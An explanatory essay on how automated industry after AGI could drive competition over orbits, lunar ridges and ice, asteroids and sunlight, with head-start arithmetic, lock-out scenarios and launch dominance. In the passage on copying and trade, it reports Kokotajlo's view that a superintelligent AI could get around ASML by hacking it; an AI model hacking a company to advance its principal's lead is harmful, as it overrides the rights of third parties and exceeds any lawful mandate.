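Construction at this speed requires AI that can run mines and factories without people, and robots for it to control. Binder wrote in August 2026 that no one knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years after AGI arrives, and to double again in another two. Over the first few years, Binder expects robot production to rise from almost nothing to tens of millions a year.

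The contestant would then have to put the first machines in space. Armstrong guessed that the whole world, if it wanted to, could lay the first square kilometre of panels on Mercury in about 15 years, and automated industry should be faster. If AGI arrived in 2030, construction could plausibly start as early as the second half of the 2030s, while AGI in 2050 would push the start to the late 2050s. The essay on three stages of competition gives a similar range, 2035 to 2060.

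Even with an early start, the date of a swarm depends on how quickly industry doubles. If a million tonnes of industry were in place by 2036, it would reach a 0.1% swarm around 2073 if it doubled every year, or in 2039 if it doubled every month. The Metaculus forecast of a 0.3% chance covers only the first five years after AGI, so it is a poor guide to the chance after fifteen years.

The most useful early sign would be a measured doubling time for factories that run without human labour. In March 2026, the economist Phil Trammell discussed on Forethought's podcast ForeCast how to measure whether capital is becoming self-replicating. If robots made most of the parts for new robots but their numbers still took three years to double, the monthly column of the table would look far-fetched. A doubling time of a few months on Earth would make that column worth taking seriously for factories on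 Earth, but not yet for factories in space.

Off Earth, forecasters should look for a plant that makes working collectors from lunar or asteroid material. They should ask how much of each collector's mass came from Earth and how long the plant took to turn raw rock into collectors producing useful power. If the plant still imported a tenth of each collector, the estimate for a large swarm would remain almost unchanged, however many collectors it made. A plant that could make its own chips, even crude ones, would remove one of the biggest reasons to expect a long wait.

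## Finding which resources run short first

Competitors have a reason to hurry only over resources that could run out. Identifying these involves checking whether the supply is limited, whether one user's share leaves less for others, whether a user can keep that share, and when demand will reach supply. Radio frequencies can run out because two satellites that transmit on the same frequency to the same area interfere with each other. Any number of people can receive GPS signals without leaving less for others, so those signals cannot run out.

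If demand D doubles every T years and the supply S stays fixed, demand reaches supply after T × log₂(S/D) years. A resource that is 99.9% unused is about ten doublings from being fully used. That takes 20 years for an industry that doubles every two years, and ten months for one that doubles every month. A shortage does little harm, though, to a user who can switch to a substitute that is nearly as good.

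### Low Earth orbits and the day-night line

Shi and Christensen (2026), in *To ODC or not to ODC*, count more than 15,000 active satellites in May 2026. There were about 2,200 at the end of 2019. The number has doubled roughly every two years and four months, and at that pace it would reach a million around 2040.

In January 2026 SpaceX applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites' use of radio, to launch up to a million satellites that would work as AI data centres. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company's description of them as a first step towards a civilisation that can harness the Sun's full power. But even if each satellite used a megawatt, the whole fleet would use less than a hundredth of a trillionth of the Sun's output.

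The FCC approved the network, now called Starmind, on 25 November 2026. According to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*, SpaceX may use altitudes from 500 to 1,002 km, though it asked for up to 2,000 km. It must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and one million by 2040. In January, the FCC (2026) was more cautious about Starlink, SpaceX's internet network, raising the limit on second-generation satellites to 15,000 and deferring a decision on any more.

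Starmind's satellites would be 70 to 75 metres in size, according to Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. Low orbit has plenty of room for objects that big, but many of the planned data centres would use the same small part of it. A satellite in a *dawn-dusk orbit* follows the line between day and night, so its panels are almost always in sunlight. Only a narrow set of paths at any one altitude stays on that line. Starcloud, an American startup, has applied for 88,000 satellites in such orbits, and Cowboy Space for 20,000.

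How many satellites would fit depends on how closely operators are willing to pack them. A ring in the middle of Starmind's range is about 45,000 km around. If operators stacked rings 5 km apart from 500 to 1,000 km in altitude, with satellites 50 km apart along each ring, they could fit about 90,000, barely more than Starcloud wants for itself. With 1 km between rings and 10 km between satellites, they could fit more than two million. They could also use orbits slightly off the day-night line, but satellites there would spend more time in shadow.

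Tight spacing requires operators to trust one another. Satellites can follow the line in either direction, and two travelling in opposite directions would approach each other at about 15 km a second, so all operators at a given altitude would have to agree on a direction. Even then, dead satellites could not be steered to comply. Shi and Christensen warn that rules written for single satellites work badly at this scale. If 99% of a million satellites left orbit as planned, the other 10,000 would remain as debris.

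An operator with a large fleet in a good orbital band can hold it in practice without owning it, because newcomers would have to weave through the fleet. Licensing does little about this. Shi and Christensen point out that it deals mainly with radio interference and may miss physical crowding, especially for fleets that communicate by laser. Starmind is such a fleet. Its licence allows radio only as a backup, so it hardly needs the frequencies that regulators ration, and they don't ration room on the day-night line.

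Satellites also use up dark sky. In *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, Marcia Smith (2026) reports that the American Astronomical Society was "disheartened and dismayed" by the approval. The FCC held that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction. Smith also notes that the FCC has so far approved no American application for orbital data centres other than SpaceX's.

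### Filing for satellites that may never fly

Countries claim more radio spectrum for satellites than they use. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates frequencies between countries, lets a country file for a network before it has the rockets to launch it. *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU* (Forrester, 2026) reports that the filer must launch a tenth of the fleet within nine years, half within 12 and all within 14. Later applicants for the same frequencies must coordinate with the earlier filer, even if that filer has launched nothing.

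Chinese applicants filed for more than 200,000 satellites in the last week of December 2025, the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported. Two networks of 96,714 satellites each, CTC-1 and CTC-2, made up most of the total. The institute behind both had registered only that month. Forrester puts China's existing fleet at between 1,300 and 1,900 satellites.

Grey (2026), in *The 200,000-Satellite Filing*, reads the filings as strategy rather than a near-term launch plan, and China in Space, in *Chinese News Outlets Say Giant Constellation Filing Is Lawful*, thinks the full networks are very unlikely to be launched. The deadlines support that reading. To keep the two CTC networks at the size filed, the institute would have to launch about 19,000 satellites by the end of 2034. Filing costs little in comparison and puts China ahead of later applicants in the queue.

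China is actually building far fewer computing satellites. ADA Space, a Chinese company, launched eight in October 2026. Deng (2026), in *China launches eight new satellites to advance space-based AI computing network*, reports that the company plans about 1,000 before 2030 and 2,800 before 2035. Yicai Global's *Shanghai Unveils New GW-Class Space-Based Computing Network Project* (2026) describes two projects in Shanghai. The Pearl network would eventually use around a gigawatt, with tests in orbit from 2027, and Star Pivot has a target of 1,000 satellites.

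SpaceX hopes to escape limits on building data centres on Earth by putting them in orbit, while China hopes to process satellite data where satellites collect it, according to Xin (2026) in *China targets new space-based computing network to process data born in orbit*. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space Based Data Center Architectures* (2026) finds that China is also fitting orbital computing into a wider military and intelligence strategy.

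### Whether data centres in orbit will pay

Demand for dawn-dusk orbits will stay low if computing there costs too much. A solar panel in such an orbit produces three to five times as much energy as one at a good site on the ground, but launching it adds to the cost. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that a gigawatt of computing over five years costs $36.8 billion with the cheapest option on the ground, solar panels with gas backup.

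| Launch price per kg | Reuse of Starship needed | Cost per gigawatt in orbit | Compared with the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | Booster only | $48.2 billion | 31% more |
| $100 | About 10 flights per ship | $35.0 billion | 5% less |
| $50 | About 25 flights per ship | $30.3 billion | 18% less |

Launch now costs around $1,500 a kilogram. The two cheaper cases also assume lighter hardware, so cheap rockets alone would not deliver those savings. The savings cannot grow much, because $25.6 billion of every total goes on chips and other computing equipment. The model includes a penalty because nobody can repair the chips in orbit. If 9% fail each year, 38% have failed after five years. Cooling, a common objection, is a small part of the modeled cost, though radiators of the kind the model assumes have not yet flown on a large scale.

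The number of launches may be a tighter limit than their price. American site approvals allow 145 Starship launches a year, which Forethought equates to about half a gigawatt of computing. At SpaceX's figure of 75 kilowatts per tonne, the same launches would carry about 1.6 gigawatts. TeleSemana's *Starmind ya tiene chip de NVIDIA y fecha de lanzamiento* (2026) notes that independent models put the required mass at two to four times SpaceX's estimate, which would explain the gap. If satellites last five years, launches at the current cap could sustain a fleet of only 2.5 to 8 gigawatts.

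Forecasts of when large data centres will operate in orbit differ by decades. Giella (2026), in *Data centers in space*, reports that Elon Musk expects a large deployment by 2028. Karen Howard of the US Government Accountability Office expects truly large orbital data centres in the mid-2030s, and Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, considers them "highly unlikely" to be practical in the next decade or two. Howard has the least to gain from her forecast, since Musk sells rockets and Garman sells computing on the ground. Forethought, whose estimate is close to hers, expects little computing in orbit before 2030 but thinks that orbit could take much of the new capacity built during the 2030s, even without transformative AI.

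Starship has made progress since Forethought published that estimate in May. It reached orbit and released satellites in September, and in November SpaceX caught a ship returning from orbit, according to *Is Starmind Realistic?* (Kennedy, 2026). In *Starmind*, Canales (2026) still expects a pilot fleet at most, and points out that the FCC did not require SpaceX to post a bond that it would forfeit if it missed its deadlines. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite operator that opposed the licence, but the launch figures give independent reasons for doubt.

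### Geostationary slots

A satellite orbiting 35,786 km above the equator matches Earth's rotation and stays above one spot. Only one orbit does this. Satellites that serve the same region on the same frequencies usually have to sit about two degrees apart, which leaves around 180 positions. Demand for the most popular positions caught up with supply decades ago. Operators keep their positions through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU).

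This shortage has little to do with AI. Low-orbit networks can now do much of what geostationary satellites do, and the greater height of geostationary orbit makes launches more expensive and signals slower. Only one project in Shi and Christensen's list of planned orbital data centres would use the geostationary ring. It comes from the Japanese company Space Compass and would have three or more satellites.

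### Sunlit ridges and ice on the Moon

The Moon's axis is almost upright, so a few high ridges near its poles are in sunlight for most of the year, while the floors of some nearby craters are always in shadow. A base's builders would want the ridges for power and the craters for ice, which they could turn into drinking water, oxygen and rocket fuel.

In *The Peaks of Eternal Light*, Elvis, Milligan and Krolikowski (2016) estimate that the best-lit ground on the Moon totals about one square kilometre, out of a surface of 38 million. They imagine a country placing a solar telescope on one of these peaks. The telescope would work only if nobody disturbed it, so its owner could ask everyone else to stay away and would in effect hold the peak without claiming it. They think existing technology could do this fairly easily.

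*Towers on the Peaks of Eternal Light* (Ross et al., 2021) calculates that solar panels on towers up to 20 metres high near the Moon's south pole could supply about 6 megawatts from places lit more than 90% of the time. Accepting places lit 70% of the time would raise this to 55 megawatts, and towers two kilometres high could supply thousands of megawatts. NASA wants a 100-kilowatt reactor ready to launch to the Moon by 2030. With 20-metre towers, the best-lit sites could power about 60 bases using 100 kilowatts each, but an industry that started at 100 kilowatts would outgrow them in six doublings. For a base, reactors are a good substitute for these sites, and a growing industry could lay panels over far more of the Moon and accept periods of darkness.

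Ice is more plentiful, though its location and purity are uncertain. Permanent shadow covers around 16,000 square kilometres near the Moon's south pole. In 2009, NASA crashed a rocket stage into a crater there, and the material it threw up was about 5% water. Radar measurements suggested at least 600 million tonnes of ice near the north pole. That would last 60,000 years at 10,000 tonnes a year, but only 16 years if use started at that rate and doubled every year.

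The two leading lunar programmes, American and Chinese, are both heading for the Moon's south pole. A presidential order of December 2025 calls for Americans to return to the Moon by 2028 and for the first parts of a permanent outpost by 2030. In February 2026 NASA replaced its planned 2027 landing with a docking test in Earth orbit and set the first landing for 2028. Its VIPER rover, which will look for ice, is due to be delivered in late 2027. China scheduled Chang'e 7, a robotic mission that will also look for ice at the south pole, for August 2026, and plans Chang'e 8 for around 2028. It aims to land astronauts by 2030 and to have a basic research station near the pole by 2035.

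Some of the landing areas that the two countries have considered overlap. The countries might interfere with each other there well before power runs short, because a lander's exhaust can blast dust and grit over nearby equipment.

### Asteroids that are easy to reach

Space agencies have so far brought back about 127 grams of asteroid material. NASA's OSIRIS-REx returned 121.6 grams in 2023, and Japan's Hayabusa2 returned 5.4 grams in 2020. An earlier Japanese mission collected less than a thousandth of a gram. China's Tianwen-2, which left Earth in 2025, is due to bring back more in 2027.

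No company has yet returned material from an asteroid. Two early ones, Planetary Resources and Deep Space Industries, ran short of money and had new owners by early 2019. AstroForge, an American startup, launched a probe called Odin towards an asteroid in February 2025 and soon lost contact with it. It has been preparing a second probe, which is meant to land on an asteroid. Karman+, another startup, has planned its first flight for 2027.

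The case for mining within ten years is that these probes are cheap and Starship could make them cheaper. Water could be the first product, since customers already in orbit would otherwise have to pay to launch it from Earth. Platinum is harder to justify. OSIRIS-REx cost more than $1 billion, so each gram it returned cost roughly 100,000 times as much as a gram of platinum. A mission designed for mining would cost much less per gram, but it would also have to extract and refine the metal, which nobody has done in space. A company may well bring back a sample by 2036, but a profitable mine by then is much less likely.

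Good targets for mining could still run short. Elvis (2014), in *How Many Ore-Bearing Asteroids?*, estimates that only about ten near-Earth asteroids would be worth mining for platinum and similar metals, because a target has to be rich in metal, at least 100 metres wide and very easy to reach. The estimate is very uncertain. There would be about ten times as many targets if a spacecraft could change its speed by 5.7 km a second instead of 4.5, so the shortage is partly due to the limits of rockets and would ease as they improved. Around 9,000 asteroids, most of them small, might be worth mining for water.

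### Close orbits around the Sun, then matter and light

Nobody competes for orbits near the Sun yet, but they would become valuable to anyone building a Dyson swarm. A collector there needs less material for each watt, and it catches sunlight before the light reaches anyone farther out.

Earth's clear view of the Sun could run short while 99.9% of sunlight is still unclaimed. A swarm that caught the other 0.1% would dim Earth by only 0.1% if its collectors were spread evenly in all directions. If they were instead packed edge to edge into a single ring at Mercury's distance from the Sun, they would form a band about 116,000 km wide. A ring in the plane of Earth's orbit would block roughly 17% of Earth's sunlight all year, enough to freeze much of the planet. Tilting the ring by seven degrees, like Mercury's orbit, would limit the shadow to about a week, twice a year.

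The total supply of matter and sunlight would run short last. Human energy use would have to double about 44 times to equal the Sun's output, and half of that output would still be unused one doubling before the end.

### Which of today's contests are over scarce things

Priority in the queue for radio spectrum is scarce, which is why China files for satellites it may never launch. Room in dawn-dusk orbits could become scarce in the 2030s if launches become cheap enough. But orbital data centres are mostly a convenience, because even in Forethought's most favourable case for them, a country with no room in orbit could build the same computing power on the ground at about a fifth more cost. That would change if limits on power or heat made it much harder to build on Earth.

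The best-lit ridges on the Moon are scarce enough to justify arriving early, though a latecomer could limit the loss by using nuclear reactors for power. The race to land astronauts is largely about prestige. The sites that Chinese scientists have discussed for their first crewed landing are mostly far from the pole, and the first landing won't reduce the ice available to whoever lands second. Governments also treat orbital computing partly as a source of national prestige. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) quotes the FCC's chairman as saying that the United States is leading the world into "the era of super intelligence".

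There is hardly any competition for asteroids yet. Matter and sunlight could be the most important resources in the long run, but nobody has a reason to fight over them today. Self-replicating industry could change that within a few decades, or within a few years if it doubled every month.

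## Working out what a head start is worth

An actor that gets self-replicating industry into space before its rivals has a first-mover advantage, and its size depends mostly on the doubling time. Suppose two actors start with the same machinery and double it every T years, but one starts L years earlier. After t years the leader has doubled t/T times and the follower (t − L)/T times. Dividing one size by the other, t cancels out and leaves

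R = 2^(L/T).

The leader stays R times as large for as long as both keep growing. If they grow until they have used up all the matter, the leader ends up with R/(1 + R) of it.

| Doubling time | Leader's size after a one-year head start (follower = 1) | Leader's final share | Head start that yields a 90% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 1.15 | 53% | 16 years |
| One year | 2 | 67% | 3.2 years |
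| Eight months | 2.8 | 74% | 2.1 years |
| One month | 4,096 | 99.98% | 3.2 months |

People who disagree about whether a year's lead would settle the contest may therefore just be assuming different doubling times.

### When the rivals are not identical

The follower can cancel the lead by starting with R times as much machinery as the leader did. For a one-year lead, that means twice as much if the doubling time is one year and 4,096 times as much if it is one month. In the one-month case, if the leader began with a million tonnes, the follower would have to launch about four billion tonnes, which would take about 41 million rocket flights at 100 tonnes each.

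Growing slightly faster is an easier way to catch up. If the leader needs N doublings to finish its swarm, a follower that starts a time L later can finish at the same time by making each doubling L/N shorter. Growing from a million tonnes to a 0.1% swarm takes 36.5 doublings, so a follower that starts a year late has to save ten days on each. If the leader doubles every year, a 3% shorter doubling time is enough. If the leader doubles every month, the follower has to double in about 20 days, which is much harder.

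A lead also stops compounding once something other than the number of machines limits growth. Heat could make dismantling Mercury take more than a century, and a miner working at that limit who starts a year earlier gains only one more year of output.

### The price of catching up

Jordan Stone's essay on three stages of competition measures a lead by how much a rival would have to spend to match it. It estimates that a first mover's collector area would grow about 80-fold in the first four years after the feedback loop began, and 150-fold in five. If the first mover had invested $500 million, a rival that noticed after four years would have to spend $40 billion to catch up, and one that noticed after five years would have to spend $75 billion.

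Growing 80-fold in four years means doubling every seven and a half months, close to the average in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan. The dollar amounts are less certain, because Stone offers the $500 million only as an example. Eighty times that is $40 billion, which many governments and a few companies could raise. It is little more than the estimated cost of a gigawatt of computing on the ground. But at today's price of around $1,500 a kilogram, $500 million would launch about 330 tonnes, with nothing left for the machinery. Launching a million tonnes would cost $100 billion even at $100 a kilogram, and hardly anyone could raise 80 times that, or $8 trillion.

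The calculation also holds the rival's wealth and the price of hardware fixed. If automated industry on Earth doubled every year, the rival's economy would grow 16-fold during those four years. To match the leader, the rival would then have to spend about 5 times the share of its economy that the leader originally spent, rather than 80 times. Stone also worries that the rival might be unable to build and launch that much hardware quickly, whatever it was willing to pay.

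### Outgrowing the world without leaving it

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that a lead on Earth could grow on its own. If two economies double at the same steady rate, their ratio never changes. But AGI would let a country turn output into more labour, which makes more output, so growth itself could speed up. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

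Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is an economy's starting size and k is a constant. An economy that follows it grows at a rate proportional to its size, so the larger one pulls away. Take two that begin with 60% and 40% of world output. By the time the larger has grown 100-fold, the smaller has not quite tripled, and the larger has 98% of the total.

Trade complicates this, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest this way. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

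No country makes everything it needs, but Davidson thinks a leader could gradually cut its trade ties. If its economy was doubling every few months, it might accept a few weeks of slower growth in exchange for lasting dominance. Members of a winning bloc might still hesitate to leave others behind, because some of them could be left behind later. If 51 of 100 equal partners can exclude the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later exclude the remaining 25. Davidson doubts that this would deter a single country, whose government could stop part of it from breaking away, or a bloc with a strong shared ideology.

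Davidson takes most seriously the objection that lagging countries would copy the leader's technology. To prevent this, the leader would have to stop its companies from selling AI services and robots abroad, even though those sales would make it richer. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology at home.

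A single company might be better at refusing such sales. Forethought considers a company that starts with $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before rivals match its AI. To overtake the $400 trillion that everyone else owns, it would have to double its capital every month. Davidson originally doubted that growth would be that fast immediately after AGI, but later said it was more plausible if a burst of AI software progress came first.

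In Davidson's argument, space matters mainly because it could make a lead permanent. Suppose better technology gives one country 90% of world output. Once technology stops improving, other countries can copy it and catch up. But if the leader has already taken 90% of the solar system's resources, the others will have only a tenth of the energy and matter to use, even if they copy every machine the leader has. In this case, space preserves the leader's share without increasing it. Davidson leaves open whether a leader could use space to turn a 60% share on Earth into a 90% share in space.

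### A model of leads that shrink or grow

The head-start formula sits on the boundary between leads that fade and leads that feed on themselves. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, models both sides of it for two economies after AGI. The leader has an edge x in the quality of its AI and an edge z in how widely it uses that AI. Left alone, each edge shrinks as the follower catches up, at rates a and b. But wider use produces experience that improves the technology, with strength β, and better technology encourages wider use, with strength ρ. In the simplest version, with plentiful hardware and fast investment, the lead grows if

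βρ > ab.

This can happen even if AI does not speed up its own improvement. In one of Sytsma's examples, each edge alone would halve in about three and a half years (a = b = 0.2), but the links between them are so strong (β = ρ = 0.9) that the gap widens anyway. Scarce hardware does not necessarily help the follower, because a richer leader can buy more of it.

Sytsma ran the full model 4,000 times with leads of 3 to 24 months. The lead faded in about 20% of runs, whatever its initial length. A three-month lead grew into a 100-fold income gap within 20 years in 39–46% of runs, depending on how fast investment adjusted. A two-year lead, eight times as long, did so in only 58–62%.

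These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not forecasts. About five-eighths of the runs assume that better AI speeds up its own improvement. Nearly 80% of those runs reached the 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely, and it leaves out alliances and war.

Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower resists once the leader is five times as rich. The strongest measures, representing tight controls on advanced chips and their supply chains, prevented 93% of 100-fold gaps without self-improving AI but only 12% with it.

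### Whether moving to space first could reverse the order

Davidson pointed out in a comment on Stone's essay that if a lead on Earth can do all this, space may not add much. Stone replied that an early mover might shut others out of space, defend the resources it reached first, or start growing there sooner, which could give it an advantage once growth on Earth slowed. In reply to Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, Stone argued that even a much weaker country could overtake the leader by turning to space. That country might already own mines and factories there, or spend a share of its income that others would consider reckless. If its economy were a tenth the size of the leader's and both eventually invested the same share in space, it would need a head start of 3.3 doublings to match the leader there. That is over three years if industry in space doubles every year,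 but about 100 days if it doubles every month.

Leaving Earth early can also be a mistake for the weaker country. If industry doubles every six months on Earth but every year in space, a country that waits a year can send four times as much machinery, while the machinery its rival sent early has only doubled. The late starter then has twice as much machinery in space, provided its launch capacity has kept up. An early start helps only once industry grows faster in space than on Earth, or if the early arrival can take something that later ones can't replace. Earth's heat limit should eventually make growth faster in space, but energy use could double a dozen or so times before then.

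Kokotajlo argued that a year's gap would be decisive and therefore would not occur. Anyone able to build self-replicating industry in space could presumably build it on Earth too, and would be racing to grow. Waiting a year would be like the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century.

That is a good reason to doubt that a capable rival would do nothing. But one side could still get the necessary AI or robots months before the other. Governments also misjudge one another, and a licensing dispute or a failed rocket could cause a delay of a few months, which matters a great deal if industry doubles monthly.

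Stone guesses that the contest on Earth will settle about 70% of who controls the long-term future and the contest for the Sun about 30%. Stone also concedes that a superintelligent AI on Earth might defeat someone who owned a Dyson swarm but had only weaker AI.

### Starting a swarm in secret

A rival cannot respond to a project it doesn't know about, and Stone suggests that a first mover could pose as an asteroid miner for years. Thin collectors turned edge-on to Earth would be nearly invisible, and asteroids on the far side of the Sun would be hard to observe. If somebody noticed the collectors, the owner could claim they only powered the mine. Stone is about 20% confident that anyone could succeed at this, and doubts that it would work for long.

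Even 20% may be generous for complete secrecy. One reader of the essay pointed out that most of the technology does not exist yet, and that developing it quickly would take a programme larger than Apollo, which would be hard to hide. The collectors would be hard to hide too. A collector facing the Sun is edge-on to Earth only at certain points in its orbit, and a telescope a quarter of the way around Earth's orbit could see much of what the Sun hides from us. A million tonnes of collectors at one kilogram per square metre would cover 1,000 square kilometres, nearly the cross-section of Ganymed, the largest near-Earth asteroid. Collectors kept close to the mine to support the cover story would be conspicuous.

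A smaller start would be easier to hide, since a thousand tonnes would take only ten launches. But it would need ten doublings to reach the million tonnes that a rival might launch openly. Drawing level would take ten years of hiding at one doubling a year, or ten months at one a month, so secrecy is a concern mainly if industry in space grows very fast.

Disguise is more plausible, because a mining company would have to hide only its plans. In Stone's scenario, one or two companies come to dominate asteroid mining, then use their material to build collectors about five years before anyone else. A five-year lead would give a company 97% of the matter if the doubling time were one year, but only 67% if it were five years. The company might not have planned this from the start, so searching for a secret plan would not be enough. Rivals would do better to compare its collector area with the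 power its mines could use.

### How copying, trade and better designs erode a lead

Past technological leads have not lasted. RAND's online summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage* gives Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors as examples. Kokotajlo and Davidson debated whether AI would be an exception in the LessWrong comments on Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*.

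Kokotajlo argued that if AI let one country develop technology 100 times faster than normal, foreign engineers would still need months to take apart a new product and learn how to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Spying would also get harder, because no human would know the secrets. Davidson replied that those engineers would have AI too, and that copying should speed up as much as inventing. They largely agreed once they specified how good the follower's AI was. Davidson estimated that a six-month lead during a fast intelligence explosion might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast, which could well make copying too slow.

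They still disagreed about what happens next. Davidson expects that once software progress slows, laggards will soon have AI about as good as the leader's, and could catch up if the industrial explosion still has years to run. Kokotajlo expects the two explosions to overlap, so the leader will already own most of the world's useful machinery by then. Davidson accepted that this would be enough, but was unsure whether physical capital would double in under three months so soon. In space, a six-month lead gives the leader 80% of the matter if the doubling time is three months, and 59% if it is one year.

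Existing companies could also demand a share. Davidson's example is ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. ASML could refuse a poor offer from the leader and wait six months to deal with a rival. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligent AI could get around ASML by hacking it, buying it or hiring away its staff.

A rival in space that steals the leader's design can double as fast as the leader, which keeps the gap from widening but doesn't close it. A later arrival with a better design can close the gap if the leader doesn't copy that design. If the leader doubles every year and the newcomer every six months, the newcomer makes up a one-year lead within a year of starting. The leader would have strong reason to copy the better design, though, and could convert quickly because half its machines would be less than a year old.

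Trade could undo a lead faster than anything else. If machinery doubles every month, a one-year head start gives the leader 4,096 times as much as its rival. If the leader's companies then sold the rival a tenth of that machinery, the ratio would fall to about nine to one.

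## Testing whether a leader could lock others out of space

A leader that expects copying and trade to erode its advantage could try to keep rivals from reaching space. In a *soft lock-out*, it occupies scarce sites or orbits first, so latecomers need more resources to get worse ones. In a *hard lock-out*, it uses force, for example by destroying rivals' rockets as they launch.

Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, examine both. They estimate a 5% chance or so that hard lock-out gives someone a decisive strategic advantage. They put about 85% on growth in space compounding into a large lead, with a little help from lock-out, but one that a well-funded follower could still close. In the remaining 10%, space mostly reflects the balance of power on Earth. If these estimates are right, a leader would gain more from growing quickly than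 from excluding others.

The study focuses on launch because everything a rival sends to space has to leave Earth by rocket. To lock a rival out, the leader has to block its launches before it has self-replicating industry on the Moon or an asteroid. After that, blocking launches only cuts off what the rival still imports from Earth, such as chips.

### What occupying the best places would cost a rival

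A company that fills an orbit with profitable data centres excludes others as a side effect, so soft lock-out requires little or no planning. Stone and colleagues mainly consider this case and one in which a leader claims the best sites on the Moon. They estimate that the two together could raise a rival's cost of establishing a comparable presence in space by $49–73 billion, or 5–7% of a build costing about $1 trillion.

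The premium is small because most of the scarce places have substitutes. Reactors can replace sunlit lunar ridges as a source of power, and data centres on the ground can replace those in orbit along the day-night line. By the head-start formula, a rival that gets 7% less machinery for each dollar is about a tenth of a doubling behind. This lag is five weeks if industry doubles every year and three days if it doubles every month.

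The premium might matter more to a small country. If much of it is a fixed cost, such as developing a lunar reactor, it could make a $20 billion base unaffordable while barely affecting a trillion-dollar programme. Soft lock-out might therefore reduce the number of competitors without stopping the leader's strongest rival.

### Why one country could have 99% of launch capacity

Rockets are harder to replace than ridges. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) bases its estimate of a 99% American share of launch capacity on SpaceX's Starship.

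All countries together launched about 2,000 tonnes of payload in 2024, according to Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025). American site approvals allow 145 Starship flights a year, which would carry 14,500 tonnes at 100 tonnes each. If the rest of the world launched 300 tonnes a year, the American share of payload would be about 98%. With 300 Starship flights a year, it would be about 99%.

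By the same calculation, the American share would fall to about 90% if a rival flew a rocket of Starship's size just 30 times a year against those 300 American flights. The United States would still launch ten times as much as everyone else, but its rival could put a thousand tonnes of machinery into space in four months. The 99% share would therefore last only until somebody else built a comparable rocket.

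### How a company could do the excluding

The Bennett School's paper *Outsourcing the final frontier* compares SpaceX with the East India companies, a comparison that suggests how a private firm could achieve soft lock-out. In 1600 the English crown gave a group of merchants a monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. The Dutch company, founded two years later, could build forts, keep soldiers and make treaties. Investors paid for both states' overseas presence, and each state came to depend on its company to provide it. By 1765 the English company was collecting taxes in Bengal, and the British government did not take over its territory until 1858.

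SpaceX controls the route to orbit without an army or a legal monopoly. Launches are scarce, and it sells them to companies that compete with its own satellite network, Starlink. Aviation Week's *The Space Launch Bottleneck* describes satellite companies struggling to find launches, and discusses the recent failure of a Vulcan rocket launching for Amazon Leo, a Starlink competitor. During a shortage, a rocket owner can launch its own satellites first without openly refusing anyone.

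A leader could exclude others more effectively through launch prices than by occupying sites. Forethought estimates that a fall in launch prices from $250 to $50 a kilogram, together with lighter hardware, would cut the cost of a gigawatt of orbital data centres by 37%. A launch company that kept those savings to itself would have a much larger advantage over its customers than the 5–7% it would get from holding the best sites.

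The comparison is weaker on government control. The East India companies operated months away from the governments that chartered them, whereas SpaceX launches from American soil and needs American licences. The US government could require SpaceX to treat American competitors equally, but it would have little reason to do the same for Chinese ones, and American export rules already keep Chinese satellites off American rockets. A firm's commercial choices could therefore lock out a whole country without any government having ordered it.

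### Shooting down rockets as they climb

The United States is already planning weapons that could be used to attempt a hard lock-out. Golden Dome, its missile-defence programme, includes interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles during the *boost phase*, while their engines are still burning. The same approach could be used against a rocket carrying a lunar factory, since any climbing rocket is large, bright and fragile. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) traces the idea of orbital interceptors to a 1961 Air Force programme and describes the current plan as more or less a revival of Brilliant Pebbles, a design from Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative.

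The difficulty is having an interceptor close enough to a rocket when it launches. If each interceptor could reach a rocket up to 750 km away in the few minutes available, it would cover about 0.35% of Earth's surface at any moment. The owner would therefore need nearly 300 in orbit to have, on average, one within range of a given launch site. If a rival launched ten rockets at once from that site, the owner would need ten interceptors within range, and so nearly 3,000 in orbit.

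Stone and colleagues estimate that a system designed to block launches from today's fixed sites would cost $150–390 billion to set up and $0.6–1.6 trillion over 20 years. They cite an estimate of about $1.2 trillion for Golden Dome over the same period. The United States could therefore acquire much of the ability to block launches through its spending on missile defence. But the United States would need a larger system if a rival launched from ships or built many new sites.

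Interceptors can miss more cargo rockets than missiles, because a single warhead can destroy a city, while a single cargo rocket usually matters little. Self-replicating industry would remove much of this room for error. If interceptors destroyed nine in ten of a rival's hundred rockets, the remaining ten could still deliver a thousand tonnes of machinery, which would need only ten doublings to reach a million tonnes. The rival would be far behind the leader, but the leader would then have to attack it in space.

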